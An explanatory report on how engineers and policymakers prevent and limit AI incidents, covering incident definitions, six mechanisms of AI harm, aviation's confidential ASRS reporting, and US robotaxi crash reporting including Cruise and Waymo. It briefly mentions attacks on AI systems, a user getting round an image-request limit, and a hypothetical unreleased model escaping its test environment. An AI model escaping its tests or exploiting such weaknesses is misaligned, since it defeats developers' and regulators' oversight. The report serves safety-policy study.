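# Preventing AI incidents and limiting their harm: how engineers and policymakers work together

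## What an AI incident is, and who can prevent or limit one

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Some are grave, but many resemble one at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025. Software that searches the school's camera footage for weapons mistook a 16-year-old student's empty Doritos bag for a gun. Reviewers at Omnilert, the company behind the software, checked the image, agreed that it showed a gun and sent the alert to the school district. The district's security staff saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not know it had been cancelled, so she reported it to the school's resource officer, who called the county police. According to the student's account in The Baltimore Banner, officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

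Two groups can prevent or limit events like this. Engineers build AI systems, run them and can change them. Policymakers, meaning legislators, regulators and public inspectors, decide what the people who build and use those systems must do. Both groups work on prevention, which lowers the chance of an incident, and mitigation, which limits the harm once one has begun. At Kenwood, a better detector might have prevented the alert, and a better procedure for telling the principal about the cancellation would have stopped the harm even with the same detector.

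Omnilert expressed regret and added that the process had "functioned as intended", Tsui and Sottile reported for CNN in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. Even if that is right, the event is still an AI incident, because AI incidents are defined by harm and a system can cause harm without malfunctioning.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

Public collections of AI incidents mostly follow one of two definitions, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The narrower one comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Under this definition, set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an incident must have caused one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of legally protected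 rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, is a hazard. The OECD also counts near misses as hazards, meaning events that did no harm but could readily have done so.

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive of public reports, uses a broader definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. An event counts as a near harm only if the system helped to create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system broke the chain.

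One of their borderline cases shows why the wording of the definition matters. A fraudster uses AI to clone a voice, and the victim is about to transfer the money when a bank employee steps in. This is an incident under the database's definition but a hazard under the OECD's, unless the fright damaged the victim's mental health, which the OECD also counts as harm. The fraud had deceived the victim and failed only because the employee was alert, so anyone trying to stop the next one would want to know about it. A reporting rule that copied the OECD's definition of an incident, without a separate provision for hazards, would not cover it.

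Whether near misses count as incidents also affects the totals. In an older classification of 100 records in the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Counting only confirmed harm gives 41 incidents, while including near misses gives 56. Comparisons between databases or years mean little unless the reader knows which rule was used for each count.

Even the wide definition leaves out some events. Atherton and McGregor count a dangerous robot as a near harm if a worker has to cut its power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. By that reasoning, if the principal at Kenwood had heard of the cancellation in time, the mistaken alert would probably have left no public record, since human review was part of the design. Engineers would still want to study such a case, because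 the safeguard may have barely worked. Often the only records of these cases are the company's own.

Other fields use the words differently. In aviation, an "incident" is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident, and an "accident" involves serious damage or loss of life. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly put out as an example of an incident. Statutes on AI mostly avoid the general term and define narrower ones, such as the EU's "serious incident".

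### Six routes to harm

To know what to fix after an AI incident, people need to know how the AI system was involved in the harm. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) examined how more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database came about. She found six mechanisms, then checked them against a new random sample of 200 incidents.

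Three involve someone who means to do harm. In harm by design, that person is the developer. "Nudify" apps, for example, make fake nude pictures of real people, as their makers intended. In misuse, the user intends harm but the developer did not. In 2023, members of the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator to make celebrities appear to utter hateful speech. In attacks on AI systems, outsiders exploit a weakness in the system itself. Researchers have shown, for example, that flaws in Tesla's driver-assistance software could make a car veer into oncoming traffic. Most recorded attacks were experiments of this kind and hurt nobody.

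The other three can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI failure is an error, a malfunction or a biased output. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would get. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, so its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

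Human oversight fails when the person who should catch the machine's mistakes does not. A testing company in the United Kingdom used voice recognition to find people who had sent a stand-in to their English exam. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate so high that it should have immediately discredited the software. Reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas.

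Integration harm is the least obvious of the six because the system works and nobody abuses it, yet it does damage where it is used. For example, Chicago's police installed microphones that detect gunfire. The alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, twice as many dispatches as before, and an evaluation found that officers then reached emergency callers more slowly.

One incident can involve several mechanisms. The Kenwood incident combined an AI failure with a breakdown among the people who were supposed to correct it. AI failures were the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's random sample, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. However, the database draws on journalism, so it favours events that make news and is more likely to miss a quiet integration harm like Chicago's than a deepfake.

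Hoffmann also concludes that, so far, the risk of harm correlates only weakly with how capable a model is. The Arkansas algorithm did one narrow thing, and rules that apply only above some threshold of computing power, a common stand-in for capability, would not have covered it. She bases her conclusion on the run of cases, not on a calculated correlation, and nobody can compare rates of harm without knowing how many systems of each kind are in use, which nobody knows. The cases do establish that simple systems need attention too, but because they are all past incidents, they are limited evidence about harms that only a much more capable system could do.

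### From preparation to lessons

Managing an incident has six stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover, report and learn. Much of this sequence comes from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised its current guidance on cybersecurity incidents in April 2025. In its model, NIST (2025) treats preparation as ongoing work that supports every response. Handling the incident itself consists of detection, response and recovery, and lessons from all of these activities are used to improve the others. Reporting deserves its own stage for AI because many of the people who could use the facts work outside the organisation where the incident happened.

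Preparation begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the system could do harm and what would stop each one before they launch it. For a gun detector, one entry might be that security staff cancel an alert after the principal has already seen it. Engineers use staged release to guard against hazards the analysis missed. They give a new version to a small share of users, watch what happens, and only then widen access.

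Detection depends on monitors, which raise an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit, and on logs, which record what the system did. Monitors are good at detecting that a service has slowed down or stopped, but much worse at detecting bad answers, because the software runs just as smoothly when it produces them.

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, mainly engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of them, and automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The monitors for the AI services also gave more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and engineers took about 1.7 times as long on average to bring an AI incident under control as an incident in the other services.

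Some of that gap may close as the services age, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. These were mostly failures of service, such as slow responses and broken deployments, so the 38.3% doesn't measure how people discover injuries or wrongful arrests. Monitors are unlikely to do better at detecting those. A computer can time its own responses, but no monitor in Arkansas was measuring whether a disabled person had enough care. Sidhu and colleagues point out that when harm is spread thinly over many people, the developer and the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) may be unable to detect it except through reports from the people affected. Collecting and reading complaints is therefore a safety measure for this kind of harm.

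Response means stopping the harm, often before anyone understands its cause. The least precise way is to shut off the system or one of its functions. Engineers can also respond more narrowly. In one case that Chen and colleagues describe, they blocked a malicious user who had got round a limit on image requests, then enforced the limit for everybody.

Recovery restores a working service, often by rollback, in which engineers withdraw an update and return to the earlier version. In the severe incidents at Microsoft, engineers used rollback in 15.2% of cases and rewrote code in only 7.6%, although code bugs had caused 21.5%. The engineer on call does not have time to write and test a repair. Rollback helps only if a recent change caused the problem and the earlier version was sound, and it cannot restore the hours of care that people have already lost.

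Reporting informs people outside the team, including affected users, other companies with similar systems, and a regulator. Learning from the incident then depends on root-cause analysis, which looks past the immediate fault to the conditions that allowed it. In *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, Taylor (2019) draws on his work as a reliability engineer at Google. He imagines an engineer who acknowledges an alarm in the middle of the night and goes back to bed while the problem grows. Taylor would ask whether the alarm conveyed how serious the problem was, and how many others had gone off that week, rather than dismiss the engineer and consider the matter closed. He recommends a written review both after incidents and after near misses, when the service escaped only by luck.

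At Kenwood, that kind of analysis leads from the Doritos bag to the question of who receives an alert. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team, whose head told The Baltimore Banner that "Principals are not security experts". He also said that his district had had no false positives. The routing can't explain the lack of false positives, because it doesn't affect how often the software mistakes an object for a gun. It does remove the step at which the message went astray in Baltimore County.

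### Why speed matters

Taylor reduces the damage from incidents to three things that engineers can shrink: how often they happen, how bad each one is and how long it lasts. For a continuing fault this gives a rough formula:

harm ≈ harmful events per day × harm per event × days until someone finds the fault and stops it

Suppose a benefits system underpays 20 people a day by $500 each, and officials stop it after 30 days.

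| Illustrative case | Events per day | Harm per event | Days until stopped | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | $500 | 30 | $300,000 |
| Half the fault rate | 10 | $500 | 30 | $150,000 |
| Half the time to containment | 20 | $500 | 15 | $150,000 |
| Half the fault rate, but officials react only after 600 errors | 10 | $500 | 60 | $300,000 |

Halving the fault rate prevents as much harm as halving the time to containment. But to lower the fault rate, engineers generally have to know or guess what will go wrong. Better logs, a complaints line and a tested shut-off shorten even faults that nobody foresaw, so faster containment is a sensible goal for a new kind of system.

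The last row shows why the three factors can't be treated as independent. If officials notice a problem only after enough complaints have accumulated, a rarer fault runs for longer and the total stays the same. Staged release has the same weakness. Giving the system to 5% of claimants cuts the errors to one a day, but one error a day is also harder to spot, so engineers have to monitor a small trial more closely than a full launch.

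The formula is no use when the first event is itself a catastrophe, because stopping a second one does little to help and only prevention counts. The Kenwood incident was over in minutes. Security staff cancelled the alert quickly, but the cancellation did not reach the one person who needed it. Average containment time is also a bad way to judge a company. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report from Google, Davidovič used simulations to show that such averages are a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends.

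### What engineers and policymakers each hold

Engineers have the logs, understand how the system works and have the access to change it. Without their help, outsiders have very little information. Omnilert's spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the image from Kenwood still looks like a gun to most people. The student, who had seen the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. The spokesman said the company's privacy policy prevented it from sharing the picture, so the newspaper's readers could not tell who was right.

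Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and provided an account from someone other than the company and the district. The school district had to respond to the findings in writing by 9 January, according to The Baltimore Banner. WMAR's *BCPS AI cleared of bias after chips bag triggers gun alert* recounted that the report rejected the family's suspicion that the software had been racially biased. The report did not prompt the district's new training, which the district had announced about a week after the event, well before the report came out.

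Policymakers have powers that engineers lack, and the first is to compel people to disclose what they know. In Arkansas, it took a court to do this. Hoffmann wants legislators to make incident reporting mandatory, so that the facts do not depend on whether a victim can afford to sue. The threshold is hard to set because a duty to report every near miss would give the regulator more reports than it could handle, while a duty that begins at death or serious injury would miss most of the warnings. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds, and a voluntary channel is the obvious place to report near misses.

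People will not use such a channel if they could lose their job for it. Taylor argues that investigations become shallow when the details could get someone fired, and that companies should therefore review incidents without assigning blame. A manager can promise not to punish people within the company, but protecting them from regulators and courts requires a legal safe harbour, which guarantees that someone who reports a problem in good faith will not be punished for it.

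Policymakers can also combine information from different companies. The signs of a single problem may be spread across a model's developer, a cloud provider and several firms that built products on the model, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that none of these organizations can see all the signs. Competitors have little reason to tell one another about their failures. A public body can collect the reports, remove confidential details and warn everyone else who runs a similar system.

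Finally, a government can give a regulator the power to order a halt. Engineers can switch off their own system faster than any official could, and usually should. A regulator's order matters when the company disputes the harm, or when stopping would cost it more than carrying on. This power is hard to use well because the regulator has to know what the system did and how stopping it will affect the people who rely on it, and most of that information is in the company's logs.

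## Confidential safety reporting in aviation

People who propose incident reporting for AI mostly want to copy aviation, in particular the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers use it to tell NASA about hazards and their own mistakes, in confidence and, within limits, without risking a penalty.

Confidential safety reporting in aviation began with the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, and everyone aboard died. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The United crew realised what had happened after landing and told their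 company, as Flight Safety Foundation recounts.

United warned its own pilots about the near miss, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. The pilots' association AOPA gives a different account, in which United did report the near miss to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

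### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself, but the programme it opened in 1975 had received none after six months, according to AOPA, which interviewed Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that it could not be the one to receive reports, and proposed NASA. Unlike the FAA, NASA cannot suspend a pilot's licence, and it already employed researchers who studied human error in flight. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported.

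ASRS opened on 15 April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early review of the programme. The contrast with 1975 shows that aviation workers had plenty to report and had been keeping it from the regulator. The FAA had both changed who received the reports and strengthened the incentives to file them, so the contrast can't show which change mattered more.

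### What happens to one report

A pilot taxiing at Los Angeles in heavy rain might nearly turn onto a closed stretch of pavement because she can't make out the X painted on it. This pilot is invented, but the marking is real, and the airport did act on the problem.

Someone reporting a mistake fills in a form online or on paper, with their name and address in the top strip and a description of what happened in the rest. Filing gives them two protections. First, a federal regulation, which NASA (2016) reproduces, bars the FAA from using the report in any enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of the mistake from somebody else, it may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence.

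NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions for the second protection. Her mistake must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. She must also prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she noticed it or should have noticed it.

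Two analysts read the report within five working days. NASA recruits them from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and one of them may telephone her to clarify a detail. They could not do that if reports were anonymous, which is one reason ASRS is confidential instead. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her as proof that she filed in time, and deletes its own copy of her details. Later it destroys the original report as well, so it has nothing left that could identify her. In 2012 Connell said that the programme had never breached a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports (Wood, 2012, *ASRS marks 1 million reports*).

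The analysts group reports of the same event into one record. They code the most useful ones by type and cause and add them, without names, to a public database. If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, but ASRS cannot order a repair. In this case the airport replied that its marking met the standard but was hard to see in bad weather, and that it would enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert in 2023, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, and promised to correct them.

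By the end of 2023 the programme had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. It received 106,087 reports in 2023, about 408 every working day. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million.

Most reports lead to no alert, but analysts use them to find patterns that a single report can't show. NASA credits the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight. NASA concedes that no one can know how many crashes the system has prevented.

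### How airlines, manufacturers and the regulator choose fixes

A warning about one airport is easy to act on, but the whole industry has to agree on how to fix a hazard that affects every airline. In January 1997, the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the pilots' union formed a joint team to coordinate their safety work (Bozin, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*). The next month, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). The industry and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997.

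CAST's members pool safety data, look for risks that have not yet caused an accident, and devise fixes that airlines adopt voluntarily. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports more than 100 such fixes. The data come partly from voluntary reports and partly from a shared programme whose members operate 99% of US commercial airline flights. Although adoption is voluntary, FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks CAST identified and may watch an airline more closely if it has not.

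One of these fixes concerned the automated equipment that alerts an airliner's crew when the aircraft is too close to the ground. Pilots reported that some alerts seemed wrong or overcautious, and analysts saw that crews were growing used to them. The analysts worked out which conditions set off an alert when the aircraft was in no danger. CAST then devised two changes, and reports of nuisance alerts fell. The equipment had already helped almost to eliminate crashes into terrain, but it took pilots' reports to reveal that crews were losing trust in it.

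The FAA reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It attributes the fall to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. There are two further reasons not to credit reporting alone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System was already 22 years old in 1998, and Werfelman (2024) describes research that found the risk had dropped by about half in every decade for five decades. An 83% fall is larger than that trend would predict, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

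Such percentages are also based on small numbers. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents in 23 years, with deaths equivalent to 13.9 full planeloads, so one bad crash can shift the percentages considerably.

Private flying offers a rough comparison with the airlines, because a similar committee of officials and industry worked on its safety and private pilots can also file ASRS reports. Yet FLYING's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* found no significant improvement in private flying, compared with a 74% fall in the airlines' fatal accident rate. This is probably largely because airlines can retrain every pilot and re-equip a fleet, while nobody can do that for thousands of private owners. The difference suggests that reports do little to improve safety unless someone has the means to act on them.

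In 1974 the warning had not reached the people who needed it, but before a 2025 collision the regulator did not act in time even though extensive data existed. An airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington that January, killing 67 people. Accident investigators later counted more than 15,000 incidents there since 2021 involving airliners and helicopters, and lawmakers from both parties asked why the FAA had not acted on the close calls, according to Air Freight News. Twenty-one months after the collision, AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that a committee still found safety gaps in that airspace.

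### Evidence from other fields

Hospitals also have reporting schemes, but the hospital research that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on is mostly about what staff report and why they hold back. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. This is evidence about willingness to report, but it doesn't show whether fewer patients come to harm as a result.

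The best evidence on outcomes in Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's paper comes from data breaches. They cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that US state laws requiring companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that required companies to report these breaches too, complaints fell by 13.1%.

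Kesari measured an effect on something close to harm, which nobody has done for ASRS. But the result supports a different kind of scheme, in which companies must report to an official who can punish them. Fear of the consequences probably made those companies more careful, whereas ASRS works by removing that fear.

### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim looked at reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting scheme by seven design choices. The last column of the table describes ASRS in the same way.

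| Design dimension | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments | Mainly aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, hazard in actual use, near miss, harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
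| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Information sharing and disclosure without names |

The first choice is whether a reporting scheme is meant to teach or to punish. This constrains most of the other choices because the two purposes need opposite rules. Few schemes try to do both, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both should build two separate schemes.

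Wei and Heim favour collecting reports of near misses, which by one estimate from healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Reporting near misses is usually voluntary, and researchers agree that people who report their own should not be punished. Reporting is generally mandatory only for severe harm, and the threshold must be precise because companies exploit vague ones. When US rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed and gave the regulator misleading answers. One later recalled its cars for the fault in question. Wei and Heim suggest that companies file a short report soon after discovering a serious AI incident and provide the details once they have investigated.

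Who should receive reports depends on the goal. Regulators usually take mandatory reports because they can act on them. Voluntary reports from employees are better sent to a body that cannot punish. Such a body also has less reason to avoid bad news, whereas a regulator may fear that many reports will make it look negligent. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had trouble with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. An agency that waits for the public to write in will therefore miss most of what people know, which is one more reason for AI companies to collect complaints themselves.

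### Would it work for AI?

NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for US railways, modelled on ASRS. NASA cites the scheme as a sign of how widely others have emulated ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. The industry can learn little from a scheme with so few participants.

Confidential reporting is harder in AI, most obviously because only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. ASRS received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots in February 2026, so any one of them is hard to trace once the names are removed. A report that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment would point to one of a few companies, and perhaps to one team. Removing enough detail to disguise the company could also remove the lesson. The difficulty is much smaller for deployers,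 because thousands of hospitals and banks use AI. A nurse or bank clerk could report a near miss without revealing her identity.

When the source of a report is obvious, aviation restricts what anyone may do with the information. CAST now belongs to a wider partnership, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. Companies enter a suspected hazard in a shared registry, the partnership checks whether it is real, and a specialist team works on a fix. In its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), the FAA argued that companies would hold back if the public could obtain unverified reports. The agency finalized the protection in October 2026, exempting this material from freedom-of-information requests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order's exclusions include crimes, deliberate falsification and reckless conduct.

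Confidential reporting for AI would suit an industry with few companies, and proposals for a safe harbour for frontier developers rest on similar reasoning. However, outsiders would see less. Wei and Heim worry that such a close relationship between AI companies and their regulator could lead the regulator to serve the companies.

Confidentiality also depends on who keeps the data. When the failed airline Spirit was selling data to Google in 2026, pilots' unions objected that the sale included confidential safety information (ch-aviation, *US unions oppose Spirit-Google safety data sale*). In November, the flight attendants' union announced that the objectors had withdrawn after winning privacy protections for workers (Aero Crew News, *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants*, 2026). NASA's practice of destroying the original reports seems wise, because destroyed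 reports can't be sold later.

AI also changes faster than aviation. A confusing taxiway stays confusing until someone repaints it, but a developer may replace an AI model before anyone has finished analysing a report about it. Defenders of the ASRS approach reply that it is good at spotting trouble with new technology, and FAA's *NASA Reporting* calls such reporting an accurate early warning system. That seems right for some AI problems but not others. The next update may remove a quirk of one model version, but a problem with how alerts are routed, like the one at Kenwood High School, will persist through many versions of the software.

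The hardest difference to overcome is that AI's harms are often spread out and hard to see. A pilot usually knows when she has nearly hit something, and she has a strong reason to want the hazard fixed because she is on the aircraft. The disabled people in Arkansas knew only that they had too little home care. Pesticides may be a closer parallel to AI than aircraft are. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state agencies each see part of the damage, and US authorities collect reports from all of them.

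The FAA page defends ASRS more modestly, as a way to fill the gaps left by accident investigations and mandatory reporting. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* likewise proposes combining channels, with three for AI. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have an accessible channel. All three would send reports to an independent outside body and collect the same minimum set of information. CSET recommends using them together because each has gaps. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

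The public channel would have suited the Arkansas claimants, and the voluntary one would suit the bank employee who stops a transfer to a fraudster using a cloned voice. The mandatory channel is for developers that prefer to keep a serious failure quiet, because the other two would do little about them.

CSET proposes adding an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. Aviation's equivalent is the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory power and lets the companies involved take part in its investigations. Proposals to copy ASRS can easily overlook the board, even though its investigation of the TWA crash brought United's near miss to light.

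## Crash reporting for driverless taxis in the United States

Driverless taxis, often called robotaxis, carry paying passengers in several American cities. When one crashes, its operator must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. This scheme is almost the reverse of aviation's confidential one, because companies must report directly to the regulator, which publishes most of what they send and can fine them for leaving something out.

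### The Standing General Order

NHTSA created this duty in June 2021 by serving an order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). It needed no new law because Congress had already given it the power to demand information about possible safety defects. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible for watching the road.

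Manufacturers and fleet operators must report crashes, but private drivers do not have to. A crash counts if the driving software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't omit one because the software handed back control just before impact. The reporting deadline depends on how severe the crash was.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
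|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 (or less, if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone) | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not yet checked the facts. The company can be fined up to $27,874 a day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

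NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to withhold three items as business secrets: the version of the driving software, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. An outsider trying to work out the cause of a crash would want these items most. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson questioned how much the public can learn about such deaths from redacted federal records.

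The order was stricter until June 2025. Companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and ten days to send an update. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency's staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted the agency directly after a serious crash. The 2025 amendment also ended duplicate reports of the same crash, monthly forms confirming that a company had nothing to report, and reports of some minor damage. NHTSA expects the companies' paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

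Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, criticised another cut, which ended the requirement for makers of driver-assistance systems to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. The objection has some merit, since a crash can disable a car without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital. NHTSA kept the requirement for driverless vehicles because their software has more control.

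In March 2026 NHTSA invited comments on extending the crash reporting order for three more years. Most of the 14 responses supported the extension but also proposed changes. NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. The order now names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects them to report about 5,400 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving driver assistance.

### The Cruise crash

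On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her beneath it. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to the software. The system had failed to locate the woman and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after a minor sideswipe, which is normally sensible but was dangerous with a person under the car.

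Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault. Hazard analysis was more likely to reveal it, because someone who asks what could happen after a car hits a pedestrian will soon think of a person trapped underneath.

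Cruise's reporting failure began the next morning, 3 October. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct. In the meetings, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event, but none of them mentioned the dragging aloud. A poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of the video. Cruise told journalists only that the car had braked and stopped. Quinn Emanuel blamed the failure on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive officials.

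Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order described the impact but left out the dragging. This omission is harder to excuse because a bad connection can't explain it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said it learned of the second movement from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide.

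The federal penalties came much later, starting in September 2024, when Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal that deferred prosecution. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing competition and the time and money that expansion would take. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so $2 million in fines can't have affected the decision much. Losing the permit did Cruise far more harm, because it left the company with no driverless business in its home city.

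No one can know whether Cruise would have survived if someone had described the dragging on 3 October. California might have suspended the permits for the engineering fault alone. But Cruise had a software fix ready within about five weeks, and that fix could not resolve officials' doubts about whether the company would be candid about the next crash.

NHTSA relaxed the one-day deadline, reasoning partly that companies contact the agency on their own after a serious crash. Cruise did so within a day but left out the worst part of what had happened. Its written reports mattered because investigators could later compare them with what the company had known when it filed them.

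### Waymo and the stopped school buses

The order covers only crashes, so companies do not have to report a robotaxi that breaks the law without hitting anything. Drivers across the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a driverless car belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Someone filmed it, and on 17 October NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation.

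The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, but the video showed Waymo cars repeatedly passing the buses. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, which it listed in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

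Waymo had found some of this itself. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's cars are meant to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, and some cars waiting for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and moved off to clear a path, even though the bus was stationary.

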